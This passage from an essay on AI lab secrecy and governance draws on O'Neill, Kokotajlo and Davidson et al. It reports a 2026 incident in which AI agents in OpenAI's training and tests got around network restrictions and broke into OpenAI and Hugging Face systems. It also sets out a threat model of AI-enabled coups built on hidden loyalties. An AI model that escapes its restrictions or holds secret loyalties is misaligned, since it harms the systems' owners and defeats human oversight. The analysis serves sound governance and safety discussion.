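O'Neill points out that an expert's opinion helps people only if they already have grounds to trust the expert. A useful proxy would therefore make checkable statements about what it examined, who paid for the work and what it was free to publish. It would also have to examine risks to the public. Safety auditors could meet these conditions if their contracts allowed it. An investor bound by a confidentiality agreement usually can't, even if it sincerely trusts the lab.

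### When only a few people know what a lab has built

Kokotajlo objects to secrecy mainly because it leaves enormous decisions to very few people. In 2025 he estimated that the public typically learned of a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first existed. He expects labs to wait longer before revealing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task, and to use it in the meantime to build still stronger systems. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether those systems were safe.

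Some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued briefly and decided that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects AI labs to face similar arguments, but to rely more on guesswork than the physicists did.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 supports part of the concern. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents in the company's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The delay of about two months shows that people with full access can overlook a serious problem, though outsiders might have missed this one too.

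A small group could also misuse a powerful system deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than humans could help a few people seize power, even in an established democracy. Their summary for Forethought, a research organisation, names the leaders of frontier AI projects among the likeliest plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. It gives three reasons for concern:

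- AI workers could be completely loyal to an institution's leaders, while human soldiers or officials might refuse an order.
- Somebody could build secret loyalties into a system, and others would struggle to detect them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as designing weapons or planning cyberattacks.

This is a forecast about systems that surpass top human experts, not a description of anything a lab has done. Publishing a charter wouldn't stop people planning a coup, and no register would reveal an AI system's hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that go well beyond disclosure. They want labs to enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several independent groups, and they want governments to oversee the projects more closely.

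Governance facts matter because they show how many people would have to cooperate in a plot to misuse a lab's AI system. If one founder can outvote the board and dismiss anyone who objects, a plot may need only that founder and a few engineers. If several independent people have to approve any important use of the system, a plotter has to persuade, deceive or replace each of them. Outsiders who don't know which arrangement a lab has can't tell how much depends on one person's character.

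Kokotajlo would keep model weights secret so that terrorists couldn't get them, but he would let the public know what the latest systems can do and see how leaders make the most important decisions. He suggests that labs give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models labs use internally, and publish a regularly updated argument for why those models are safe. He accepts that this would let some dangerous people learn about new abilities sooner, but many more experts could look for mistakes before a lab acted on them, although its leaders would still make the final decision.
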